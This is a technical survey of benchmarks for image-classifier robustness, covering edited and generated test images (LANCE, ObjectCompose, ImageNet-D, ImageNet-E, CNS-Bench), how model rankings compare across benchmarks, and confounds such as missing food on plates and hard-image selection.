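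The check takes the difference between CLIP's lists of numbers for the old and new pictures and compares it with the corresponding difference for the old and new captions. If the two differences point in a similar direction, the picture has changed in the way the caption did. The new picture must also fit the new caption better than the old one.

Prabhu and colleagues applied this to 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet categories, such as "dog sled" and "howler monkey", for which classifiers are known to tend to rely on context. At the end, they inspected a set of 781 edited images by hand. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

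| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Reconstruction control | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word replaced | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

The drops, which range from 4.2 to 8.0 points, are differences between averages over two sets of images that do not match one to one. A photograph may contribute several edited versions or none, depending on which pass the filters, so the edited set could contain a larger share of hard or easy photographs. Scoring each edited image against its own original would remove this problem and make full use of the method's main advantage.

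For each type of edit, Prabhu and colleagues report the absolute change in the probability that a model gives to the correct label, instead of accuracy. Background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes of domain, and ResNet-50 was the most sensitive model. A background that raises the probability by 20 points counts as much as one that lowers it by 20, so the ranking shows which edits change the probability most but not which ones lower it.

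Individual edits can still reveal a model's weaknesses. A ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled behind huskies but missed it when the dogs were changed to schnauzers. Grouping similar edits showed that dog breed affected recognition of dog sleds in general. LANCE is best at finding cases like this, which a fixed list of nuisances would probably miss.

The reconstruction control shows losses of at most 0.4 points in the table above, but it is a limited test. It confirms that null-text inversion reproduces the original photograph, as it is designed to, but doesn't show what else changes in the image when the caption is edited. The control in ImageNet-E is closer to a real edit because it redraws the background from fresh noise.

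### ObjectCompose: a mask and a prompt

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) allows a free choice of prompts while keeping the original object. A segmentation model, FastSAM, uses the category name to outline the object. Stable Diffusion's inpainting version then fills everything outside the outline according to a prompt. The prompt may name only the object, repeat a BLIP-2 caption of the original scene, or ask for a particular colour or texture ("a vivid red background").

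The researchers began with 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs that seven classifiers mostly labelled correctly. They removed those without a clear border between object and scene, such as a mountain tent with the mountain behind it, and then those that FastSAM outlined poorly. This left 5,505 photographs from 582 categories. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the seven classifiers, seven versions of CLIP and seven of EVA-CLIP, a variant with an improved training method.

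| Background | ImageNet classifiers | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 79.1 | 93.3 |
| Prompt names only the object | 95.8 | 82.9 | 93.0 |
| Caption of the original scene | 92.1 | 72.2 | 85.1 |
| Colour | 85.2 | 61.2 | 83.4 |
| Texture | 80.2 | 59.8 | 82.6 |

Accuracy in the first column is near 100% because the same seven classifiers helped to choose the photographs. A model that only just classifies a photograph correctly may fail after any change, so even harmless edits would lower accuracy somewhat. The caption prompt gives a rough estimate of this loss, since it describes the scene already in the photograph and accuracy still falls by 6.1 points. Colour edits lower accuracy by 7 points more than the caption prompt does, and texture edits by 12 points more.

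The colour and texture rows also each show the result for the worst of four prompts. The mildest texture prompt lowered the classifiers' accuracy to 89.0%, which is higher than with any colour prompt (85.2% to 87.9%). The gap between the two rows therefore depends on the wording of the prompts, and "distorted textures" describes a more severe change than "a vivid blue background".

CLIP did better on images edited with a prompt that named only the object than on the original photographs. Malik and colleagues suggest this is because the generator processes its prompts with CLIP's own text network. Another possibility is that a generator given the prompt "a picture of a goldfinch" adds further evidence for the label around the goldfinch.

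An adversarial version adjusts both the noise and the prompt's embedding to make a ResNet-50 fail. On a subset of 1,000 photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 2%, and the other six classifiers averaged about 25%. Because this version searches for the worst case, it shows that damaging backgrounds exist for most objects, but not how often they would appear in ordinary photographs.

Malik and colleagues also altered 1,127 COCO photographs to test other tasks. The average precision of Mask R-CNN, which finds and outlines objects, fell from 58.0 to 48.1 with coloured backgrounds and 45.8 with textured ones. Classifiers' accuracy on the same photographs fell from 87.2% to 66.7% with coloured backgrounds and 64.0% with textured ones. With textures, Mask R-CNN kept about 79% of its original score and the classifiers kept 73%, which fits the researchers' view that detectors cope better. However,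 the two scores measure different things, and the classifiers kept 82% on the ImageNet photographs.

The captioning test is less informative. BLIP-2 described each photograph before and after the edit, and CLIP compared the two descriptions. Their similarity was 0.84 when the editing prompt repeated the original caption, and 0.66 when it asked for colours. But a good caption should change when grass is replaced by a red backdrop, so a low score may mean that BLIP-2 described both pictures correctly.

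### How well each method protects the object

Malik and colleagues compared their method with the other two programs on the subset of 1,000 photographs. With the ImageNet-E program, the seven classifiers' accuracy fell by 2.5 points when backgrounds were made more complex and by 2.2 points when they were made simpler. These drops are much smaller than those on ImageNet-E's own photographs, probably because the strict selection left objects that are easy to recognise. The two drops are also similar, which confirms that complexity itself has little effect.

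The same classifiers lost 12.3 points of accuracy on LANCE's edited images. Malik and colleagues tested whether the new backgrounds caused this drop by masking them out. With only the object visible, accuracy averaged 84.4% on the originals and 71.6% on the LANCE versions, a 12.8-point drop that is as large as the one without masking. Masking should have removed most of the drop if the backgrounds had caused it, so LANCE had evidently altered the objects too.

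The masking may exaggerate the problem a little, since the mask could cut off part of an object that shifts during editing. Malik and colleagues were also comparing LANCE with their own method. Still, the result is consistent with how the programs work. ImageNet-E copies the object back in every round, and ObjectCompose specifies which area the inpainting model should leave unchanged, while LANCE relies only on attention maps to preserve the object.

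Yin, Li and colleagues call such unwanted changes "edits leakage" in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026). Leakage is especially harmful in segmentation, because a bus that changes shape no longer matches its pixel labels. Yin and colleagues therefore add a mask to prompt-to-prompt-style editing, directing the model's attention for an edited word, such as "red", to the area of the bus as the image is generated. A second network, ControlNet, keeps shapes consistent with the original labels. The method can change an object's colour or material, which ImageNet-E and ObjectCompose can't do because they keep the object fixed.

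### Newer editors and graded backgrounds

Recent image editors can follow a plain instruction, such as "change the stop sign to green", without a mask, caption or inversion. They are also cheap to use. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which uses edited pictures for training, reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 completed 4,396 of 5,079 attempted edits for about 643 yuan in total. However, editors don't always leave the rest of the picture unchanged. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 leading editors on 1,200 real user requests, partly on how consistent the results were with the originals, and found critical limitations.

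So far these editors appear mainly in tests of vision-language models, and two such tests include new versions of the earlier safeguards. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* compares pictures edited by Gemini with unedited pictures that Gemini has redrawn under instructions to preserve the scene. Both sets share whatever look Gemini gives its pictures, so the redrawn set serves as a reconstruction control even though the researchers can't access the model's inner workings.

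The other safeguard measures leakage directly. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits photographs with FLUX.2 and Gemini to test whether a model's explanations match its answers. A detector and a segmentation model mark the area the edit instruction refers to. The program then compares the original and edited photographs by colour, edges and structural similarity, and requires enough change inside the area and little outside it. This would catch a changed background behind a recoloured sign, but would miss an unwanted change to the sign itself.

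Researchers have also returned to pasting, in a more precise form. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, inpainted the gaps, and inserted objects from other categories. They ranked each pairing by the distance between the inserted object's category and the original object's. They measured this distance by averaging how ten classifiers represent the categories internally. By this measure, a hen is close to other birds and far from a television.

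All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. Every picture in this comparison is a composite, so damage from cutting and pasting affects both ends of the scale. Mixed-Same follows the same logic, but with one step instead of many small ones. Bersch and colleagues therefore don't count the gap between the original photographs and the closest composites as part of the decline, since recomposition may account for some of it.

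The steady decline in accuracy depends on how one defines distance. Bersch and colleagues also found it when they ranked the categories using simple classifiers trained on the features of other vision models, but distances taken from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, produced a different curve. The effect also varied by background. Most natural scenes lowered accuracy as the mismatch grew, while a smaller group of backgrounds, more often rooms and other human surroundings, made distant objects easier to recognise.

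## Does added realism change which models rank highest?

A more realistic benchmark is most useful for choosing between classifiers if it changes their ranking. Researchers who scored the same classifiers on ImageNet-C and its depth-based counterpart, ImageNet-3DCC, found nearly identical rankings. Edited and generated images give different rankings, but many of those differences are within measurement error. These images also test things that ImageNet-C doesn't, such as unusual backgrounds, so realism is only one possible cause of the differences.

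### The training methods compared

Much of the evidence comes from a single network, ResNet-50, which researchers trained in different ways to make it more robust. Five methods appear repeatedly:

- **SIN** (Stylized ImageNet) trains on photographs that a style-transfer program has repainted. A cat keeps its outline but takes on the texture of a painting, so the network has to rely less on texture.
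- **AugMix** applies randomly chosen operations, such as rotation, to copies of a photograph and blends the results. It also trains the network to give similar answers for the original and the blended versions.
- **ANT** (adversarial noise training) trains a second, small network to produce noise that fools the classifier, while the classifier learns to withstand it.
- **DeepAugment** sends photographs through an image-processing network whose internal settings it has randomly disturbed, which produces distortions that nobody designed by hand.
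- **Adversarial training** searches for the tiny change to each photograph that most misleads the classifier, then trains on the changed photograph. People usually can't see the change.

AugMix measures agreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is the network's list of probabilities for the original, and q₁ and q₂ are its lists for two blended versions, then

JS = [KL(p, m) + KL(q₁, m) + KL(q₂, m)] ÷ 3, where m = (p + q₁ + q₂) ÷ 3

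KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS is zero when all three sets agree, and training reduces it.

### ImageNet-C against ImageNet-3DCC

Kar and colleagues scored several of these ResNet-50 variants on both benchmarks and found similar general trends, with two differences. ANT had a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. In their workshop paper, they say that the depth-based benchmark exposes weaknesses that ImageNet-C does not capture. That may be true, but in both examples the gap between models shrinks without reversing their ranking.

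*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) provides a larger set of scores, from many standard networks run through the same test program. It includes a third benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), whose ten pixel corruptions were chosen to look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. They include checkerboards, sparkles and several artificial noise patterns, and are not meant to be realistic. The table gives the mCE of six convolutional networks, where lower is better.

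| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt101 | 82.2 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.9 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| ResNeXt50 | 79.7 | 69.8 | 72.9 | 66.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 75.6 | 72.1 | 76.3 | 68.2 |

All three benchmarks rank the networks in the same order, so every rank correlation between them is 1. They even place ResNet-101 just ahead of ResNet-152, although ResNet-152 is more accurate on ordinary photographs. Because ImageNet-C̄, with its checkerboards and sparkles, gives the same order as ImageNet-3DCC, with its simulated fog and focus, the order probably reflects some general resistance to distortion, with realism adding little.

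The choice of score affects the ranking of these networks more than the choice of benchmark does. On ImageNet-C, ranking by Relative mCE instead of mCE moves DenseNet121 from sixth place to fourth, and the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.83. The Relative mCE rankings on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC have a rank correlation of 0.94.

In surface-normal estimation, too, the seven models that Kar and colleagues tested rank in the same order on the ImageNet-C and depth-based corruptions, even though training on the ImageNet-C filters reduced errors much less on the depth-based set.

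Where the two benchmarks differ, depth is not necessarily the reason. Distance determines where the effect falls in only six of ImageNet-3DCC's 12 corruptions, and ImageNet-C lacks the other six too. ANT's lead over AugMix could have shrunk because ImageNet-3DCC uses a different kind of noise, such as low-light noise that also darkens the picture. Ranking models separately on the six distance-dependent corruptions and the other six would help distinguish these explanations.

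### What the overlap figures measure

Kar and colleagues also calculated how much the corruptions overlap. For one surface-normal model, they measured how far each corruption changed the prediction for each picture, then correlated these changes for every pair in a subset of the corruptions. A high correlation means that two corruptions tend to affect the same pictures most.

| Pairs compared | Mean correlation |
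|---|---|
| Two ImageNet-C corruptions | 0.32 |
| Two 3DCC corruptions | 0.28 |
| One of each | 0.30 |

The 3DCC paper concludes that its corruptions do not overlap significantly with those in ImageNet-C, but the corruptions within ImageNet-C hardly overlap with one another either. A 3DCC corruption differs from an ImageNet-C corruption about as much as two ImageNet-C corruptions differ from each other. The average correlation for mixed pairs falls exactly halfway between the averages for pairs within each set. It should be clearly lower than both if scene depth produced a separate family of difficulties.

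These figures also give no evidence about how models rank, because they come from a single model. If blur did the most damage in cluttered rooms and fog did the most in long corridors, their effects would correlate weakly from image to image, but the model that handles both best would still rank first on both tests.

Realism does help predict which pictures will cause errors. Kar and colleagues refocused 200 computer-generated indoor scenes with their own method and with Adobe After Effects. A baseline model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, clearly higher than the correlation between its errors with After Effects and with the uniform defocus filter. Depth-based blur is therefore useful for finding the scenes in which a model fails, even if it doesn't change how models rank.

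### How much of the order is ordinary accuracy?

A benchmark's ranking adds little if ordinary accuracy already puts the models in nearly the same order. For the six networks above, ordinary accuracy and mCE have a rank correlation of 0.83. Published scores for the newer benchmarks allow the same calculation.

Li and colleagues tested 14 ordinary ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-E, the benchmark of edited animal photographs. As they note, the classifiers that were more accurate before editing generally lost less accuracy after it. The rank correlation between high original accuracy and small average drop is about 0.88, and ConvNeXt-B ranks first on both measures.

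The relationship is weaker on ImageNet-D, the benchmark of hard generated images. Zhang and colleagues give results for 17 classifiers trained only on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-D is 0.64. WideResNet-50 falls from fourth to 13th, while ResNet-101 rises from sixth to second. Some of this movement is probably noise. On ImageNet-D, 13 of the 17 models score between 8% and 12%, so small differences in accuracy can change their ranks.

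A benchmark's mix of images can also determine which model ranks higher. ResNet-101 beats ViT-B/16 overall on ImageNet-D, by 12.6% to 12.0%. It does better on unusual backgrounds (12.4% against 10.5%) but worse on textures (13.7% against 16.9%) and materials (13.4% against 17.6%). Background images make up most of the total, but if the three groups counted equally, ViT-B/16 would lead by 15.0% to 13.2%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split when they compared ViT with the newer Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, which did better on backgrounds but slightly worse on textures and materials.

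### Five versions of ResNet-50

Comparing versions of one network keeps differences in size and design from affecting the rankings. Zhang and colleagues published ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D scores for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for versions trained with SIN, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment. Li and colleagues published average accuracy drops on ImageNet-E for the same five types of training. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

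| Training | ImageNet-C mCE | Rank | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) | Rank | ImageNet-E drop (points) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 5 | 10.22 | 1 | 15.72 | 3 |
| SIN | 78.5 | 4 | 8.81 | 4 | 16.98 | 5 |
| AugMix | 74.7 | 2 | 8.75 | 5 | 14.70 | 1 |
| ANT | 76.7 | 3 | 10.09 | 2 | 16.23 | 4 |
| DeepAugment | 70.3 | 1 | 9.37 | 3 | 15.28 | 2 |

For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D, the squared rank differences, from top to bottom, are 16, 0, 9, 1 and 4. They add up to 30, so

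ρ = 1 − 6 × 30 ÷ (5 × 24) = −0.5

The squared rank differences between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-E add up to 8, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.6. Those between ImageNet-D and ImageNet-E add up to 26, which gives a correlation of −0.3.

At face value, ImageNet-D nearly reverses the ImageNet-C ranking of five models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like ImageNet-C do not accurately represent real robustness in their setting, but these five models are weak evidence for that.

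Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 27 of those would give a correlation of −0.5 or lower, so two unrelated benchmarks would disagree at least this much 22.5% of the time. The correlation of 0.6 with ImageNet-E could also be chance, since 21 of the 120 rankings would give 0.6 or higher.

The ImageNet-D scores are also close together. With 4,835 images and an accuracy of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 4,835), or about 0.4 points. ANT is only 0.13 points behind the ordinary network, and AugMix is 0.06 points behind SIN. Reversing the order within both pairs would change the correlation from −0.5 to −0.1. The largest gap, 1.47 points between the ordinary network and AugMix, is harder to attribute to sampling error.

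Ranking the models by accuracy drop uses almost no information from ImageNet-D. All five score about 10% on it, so the drop depends almost entirely on accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the order by smallest drop is exactly the reverse of the order by ordinary accuracy. The correlation with ImageNet-C falls to −0.8 under this ranking, but that is weak evidence of greater disagreement between the benchmarks.

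Even the ImageNet-C order is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues rank AugMix ahead of ANT, while Kar and colleagues report the opposite and cite that order as an example of how the depth-based benchmark differs. Swapping the two models in the ImageNet-C column changes its correlation with ImageNet-D to −0.2 and lowers its correlation with ImageNet-E to 0.3.

Published ImageNet-C scores vary even for nominally the same model. Zhang and colleagues give ResNet-50 an mCE of 81.7, while Hendrycks and Dietterich gave it 76.7. Li and colleagues use 76.7 in one comparison and 68.6 for a differently trained version in another. The figures for SIN are 78.5 and 69.3. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, and training recipes also affect the scores. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reaches only 65.8% on ordinary ImageNet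 photographs instead of the usual 76%, so they may have tested only some of the categories. Because of these differences, comparing scores from two papers is not a reliable way to decide a close ranking.

Model rankings also differ between tests within ImageNet-E. When Li and colleagues made backgrounds more complex, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy of the five models (13.4 points) and AugMix the least (8.4). With adversarial backgrounds, which a program designs to cause mistakes, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least (29.9 points) and ANT the most (35.7). The rank correlation between the two tests is −0.4, about as low as the correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D.

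### Differences too large to be noise

A few changes in rank are much bigger than sampling error. The clearest involves CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On ImageNet-D, the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP labels 21.9% of the images correctly, more than any other conventional classifier in the table except another version of CLIP. On ImageNet-E, CLIP ranks last among the 16 models in the main results. Its accuracy falls by 19.1 points on average, to about 61%, compared with 84% for an ordinary ViT-B.

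Six models appear in both papers, if the ViT-B in ImageNet-E is the usual version with 16-pixel patches. Their rankings by accuracy on the altered images have a correlation of just 0.09 between the two benchmarks. Removing CLIP, an unusual model, raises the correlation to 0.9, so CLIP accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels, so it is at a disadvantage on photographs that resemble ImageNet. Before any editing, its accuracy on the animal photographs was 80.0%, compared with 95.4% for ViT-B. ImageNet-E's images are designed to stay similar to those photographs, which preserves the advantage of models trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-D's images are much less similar. ImageNet-D also used other versions of CLIP to choose its images, which complicates the comparison, although this should have hurt CLIP more than it helped.

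Model rankings may therefore depend more on how much a benchmark's images differ from ImageNet's than on how realistic they are. Someone who plans to use a classifier on pictures unlike ImageNet's would learn something from ImageNet-D that they would not learn from ImageNet-E.

Adversarial training is a second clear case. Wang and colleagues report that it improves robustness to common corruptions, but it made ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet-E. The adversarially trained version lost an average of 19.0 points of accuracy, compared with 15.7 for the ordinary one, and started from a lower accuracy (82.0% against 92.7%). It lost less than the ordinary version only when the background became simpler or when the editing program reproduced the photograph without intentionally changing it. Li and colleagues also trained versions to withstand larger adversarial changes, and these did worse still. Training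 on tiny pixel changes evidently does not prepare a network for an animal that is much smaller or turned on its side.

SIN can help on one kind of test and hurt on another. In the figures that Li and colleagues use, it lowers the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. Yet when the animal filled only 5% of the picture, the SIN network lost 24.2 points and the ordinary one 21.3. Heat maps of the areas that influenced each answer show that the SIN network often concentrated on the right object but still named it wrongly. For example, it labelled a sea urchin an acorn, which has a similar outline but a different texture. This may be because a network that relies less on texture copes better with noise, which spoils texture, but worse with small objects whose shape is hard to see.

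Some improvements carry over from one benchmark to another. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with randomly swapped backgrounds, its mCE on ImageNet-C also fell, from 68.6 to 65.8. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe of standard image changes lost 11.8 points on ImageNet-E, less than any of the five specialised methods.

The vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT scored below the older LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D, but this is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the benchmark is unique. Only the 34B version fell behind, and it also scored lower than LLaVA-1.5 on the other four image sets in their table, including ordinary ImageNet photographs (85.8% against 89.1%). Its lower rank therefore reflects weaker image classification in general, or how the researchers asked the question, rather than anything specific to ImageNet-D. At the top of the ImageNet-D list, the 13B version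 of LLaVA-NeXT, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 all score between 71.9% and 72.9%, too close to rank with confidence.

### CNS-Bench and changes in severity

CNS-Bench adds nuisances such as snow or a painted style in small steps, so models can be compared at each strength. Dünkel and colleagues found that the order of models can change as the nuisance gets stronger. In the painting style, an ordinary ViT did better than the other models at low strength and worse at high strength. The order stayed the same at all strengths in the cartoon style. Averaging over all strengths would hide the change seen in the painting style.

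Some of these changes may be due to chance. Each nuisance has about 2,300 images at each strength, so the standard error is about 0.8 points for a model with 80% accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied if their one-standard-error ranges overlap. This is a lenient test for a difference, since two equally good models would be ranked apart by chance in about 16% of comparisons if the ranges are equally wide and the errors independent. The real comparison is probably somewhat more precise because all the models label the same images.

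Model rankings also change with severity under simple filters, as Dünkel and colleagues found when they applied the ImageNet-C contrast filter at seven strengths. This is a good reason to report results at several severities for any type of image, but it is not evidence that model rankings differ between generated images and filters.

The choice of score again has a large effect. Dünkel and colleagues base most of their conclusions on relative error, which counts only the errors that a nuisance adds. They report total error in their supplement. They divide each by AlexNet's corresponding error, and lower is better.

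| Model | Relative error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| *Similar size, different designs* | | |
| VMamba | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.686 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 0.498 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.926 | 0.569 |
| *ViT-B/16, different pre-training* | | |
| MoCov3 | 0.669 | 0.379 |
| DINOv1 | 0.676 | 0.412 |
| Larger labelled dataset | 0.722 | 0.460 |
| MAE | 0.732 | 0.386 |
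| *Trained on captions* | | |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.228 | 0.445 |

VMamba has the lowest relative error in the first group, which is the basis for the claim that state-space models are the most robust design. ConvNeXt-B has the lowest total error, so it would make the fewest mistakes on these pictures. CLIP has the lowest relative error of all the models tested, but its total error is higher than ConvNeXt-B's because it makes more mistakes before the nuisance appears.

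For pre-training, total error supports the paper's conclusion better than relative error does. Models pre-trained with any of the three self-supervised methods (MoCov3, DINOv1 and MAE) make fewer total errors than those trained on a larger labelled dataset, but MAE does slightly worse than the larger dataset on relative error. It is less certain which method ranks first on relative error, because the paper gives two figures for DINOv1, one higher and one lower than MoCov3's.

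Dünkel and colleagues also tested a classifier built from a diffusion model, on a smaller set of snow and cartoon pictures. It lost 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary ViT and 5 for MAE. The classifier had no visible advantage from being built from the same kind of model that generated the test images.

A few networks can be roughly compared across ImageNet-C and CNS-Bench. Wang and colleagues found ResNet-101 more than 11 points ahead of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C's mCE, but the two are nearly tied on CNS-Bench, with total errors of 0.491 and 0.485. The papers may have used different trained versions of these networks, so this contrast still needs to be checked.

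### A comparison that would settle the question

None of these studies changes realism alone. ImageNet-3DCC adds new kinds of noise along with depth, while ImageNet-D and ImageNet-E change the content of the picture. A better experiment would compare two versions of the same corruption, one that fits the scene and one that does not.

Fog would be a good place to start. A program could make two foggy versions of each photograph, one using the photograph's own depth map and the other using a different photograph's. Both would use the same formula and range of distances, but the fog would thicken towards the real background only in the first. The researchers would then adjust the density until both versions were equally hard on average. If the models kept the same order, following the scene's depth would have added nothing to the ranking.

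The choice of models matters as much as the choice of images. The comparison should include many models with similar ordinary accuracy. With n models, the rank correlation between two unrelated benchmarks is typically about 1 ÷ √(n − 1) by chance, positive or negative, which is 0.5 for five models and 0.14 for 50.

Researchers also need to know how well each benchmark agrees with itself. They could split the photographs into two random halves, rank the models on each half, and use the result to correct the comparison:

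corrected correlation = r(A, B) ÷ √[r(A, A) × r(B, B)]

Here r(A, B) is the correlation between model rankings on half of benchmark A and half of benchmark B, while r(A, A) and r(B, B) each compare two halves of the same benchmark. If r(A, B) is 0.72, r(A, A) is 0.8 and r(B, B) is 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.85, which means that noise caused much of the apparent disagreement.

Wang and colleagues observe that developers of robust training methods have usually tested them on ImageNet-C alone. Testing those methods on several benchmarks, using the same trained networks and processing pipeline, would take little effort and be much more reliable than the five-model comparison.

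## Is the accuracy drop caused by the change being tested?

If a classifier fails on generated pictures of benches in swimming pools, its developer will want to know whether the pool is to blame. The generator may have drawn an odd bench, or the researchers may have kept only pictures that other classifiers got wrong. The accuracy drop on a benchmark of generated images is the sum of three parts:

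drop = (photo − plain) + (plain − changed) + (changed − selected)

Here "photo" is a model's accuracy on real photographs, "plain" is its accuracy on generated pictures without the nuisance, "changed" is its accuracy on generated pictures with the nuisance, and "selected" is its accuracy on the pictures the benchmark keeps. The first bracket is the gap between photographs and generated pictures. The second contains the effect of the nuisance and of anything else that changed with it, and is the only one that can show that swimming pools cause mistakes. The third is the effect of selection.

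### Empty plates in the grass

Vendrow and colleagues give a clear example of a confounding change, an unintended difference that comes with the nuisance. They prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and tested a ResNet-50 on the resulting images. It labelled only 2% of them correctly, which made it seem that grass makes plates almost unrecognisable.

Vendrow and colleagues then generated plates with ImageNet*, which uses textual inversion to make objects look more like those in ImageNet. Accuracy was now 75% for plates in the grass, compared with 90% for plain pictures of plates. The main difference between these plates and Stable Diffusion's was food, which Stable Diffusion's plates nearly always lack. When they used ImageNet* to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%.

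| Generator and prompt | Food on the plate | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet*, plain | Usually | 90 |
| ImageNet*, in the grass | Usually | 75 |
| ImageNet*, empty | No | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion, in the grass | Almost never | 2 |

Grass therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and missing food lowered it by about 84. The classifier seems to have learned to recognise food as much as plates, which is a different weakness from the one the first test seemed to reveal.

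To confirm this, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a real plate with and without food, both on a table and in the grass. If the grass were causing the errors, the classifier would fail on a full plate in the grass and recognise an empty one on the table. They conclude that the missing food caused the errors. They show the classifier's answer for each photograph but give no accuracy figure, so the photographs support the explanation but don't measure the size of the effect.

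A plain generated picture is a better control than a photograph, but it would not have solved this problem. Stable Diffusion also draws empty plates when the prompt doesn't mention grass, so accuracy would probably have been very low even before the background changed. A model that recognises only 6% of plain plates can't lose 15 points, so the measured effect of grass would also have been wrong, at close to zero.

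Other changes appear only when the nuisance is added, so a plain control can't remove them. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that some remain in CNS-Bench, so the intended nuisance may not explain every failure. They also kept some on purpose, training a separate slider for each category partly to capture a change's real-world side effects. Heavy snow, for instance, may hide a husky's paws as well as whiten the background.

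The purpose of the test determines whether such side effects are a flaw. Someone choosing a classifier for a ski resort wants to know how accurate it is in snow, with all the changes that snow normally causes. A developer trying to fix the classifier needs to know whether the hidden paws or the white background caused the mistake. A test is useful to neither of them if adding grass to an image also removes the food from the plates.

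### The gap before any change

Using generated images can change a model's accuracy even without an added nuisance. In the comparison by Dünkel and colleagues, generating images with words learned from ImageNet raised ResNet-50's accuracy on images without a nuisance from 68% to 74%. This closes most of the gap to its usual 76% on photographs, assuming the 100 categories in this test are about as hard as the other ImageNet categories.

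Filtering also changes the starting accuracy. On the filtered pictures in CNS-Bench, ResNet-50's accuracy with the slider at zero is 91%, 17 points higher than in the comparison above. The two sets of pictures differ in other ways, but this gap is larger than the 11 points ResNet-50 loses when the slider reaches scale 2. CNS-Bench largely avoids the problem by measuring every drop from its own unaltered pictures.

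Some models recognise objects more accurately in generated pictures than in photographs. Zhang and colleagues selected ImageNet-D from a larger set of generated pictures. On the part of that full set with unusual backgrounds, CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 95.8% of the objects, compared with 74.6% in ImageNet photographs and 66.9% in ObjectNet photographs. One likely reason is that a generator prompted for a backpack produces an obvious one in the middle of the picture, while photographs are often cluttered or ambiguous.

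### How selection lowers ImageNet-D scores

ImageNet-D's scores are low because it keeps only pictures that all four surrogate models mislabelled, a practice called hard-image selection. For CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the four, and unusual backgrounds, the three-part sum becomes

74.6 − 0 = (74.6 − 95.8) + (95.8 − 0)

The zero accuracy follows from the selection rule. The first bracket covers both the generator gap and the nuisance, because Zhang and colleagues give no score for plain pictures. It comes to −21.2, so moving from photographs to generated objects on strange backgrounds raised the model's accuracy by 21.2 points. Selection then lowered it from 95.8% to zero.

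Selecting pictures that surrogate models get wrong lowers the surrogates' scores most, but it also lowers the scores of models that had no part in the selection. Suppose that 90% of a collection is easy, with every model 98% accurate on it, and 10% is hard, with every model 40% accurate on it. Each model's overall accuracy is 92.2%. If the models make their mistakes independently within each group, four surrogates will all fail on about 13% of the hard pictures and almost none of the easy ones. The pictures that all four get wrong are therefore almost entirely hard, and a fifth model scores about 40% on them. That is 52 points below its accuracy on the full collection, even though no picture has been altered.

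Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on real data. They collected the ordinary ImageNet images that every surrogate model misclassified and named the set ImageNet (Failure). The table shows accuracy in per cent. For LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet (Failure) | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
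| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

All three models did worse on the selected ordinary images than on ImageNet-D. Selection alone lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, compared with 46 points for ImageNet-D, which combines selection with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials.

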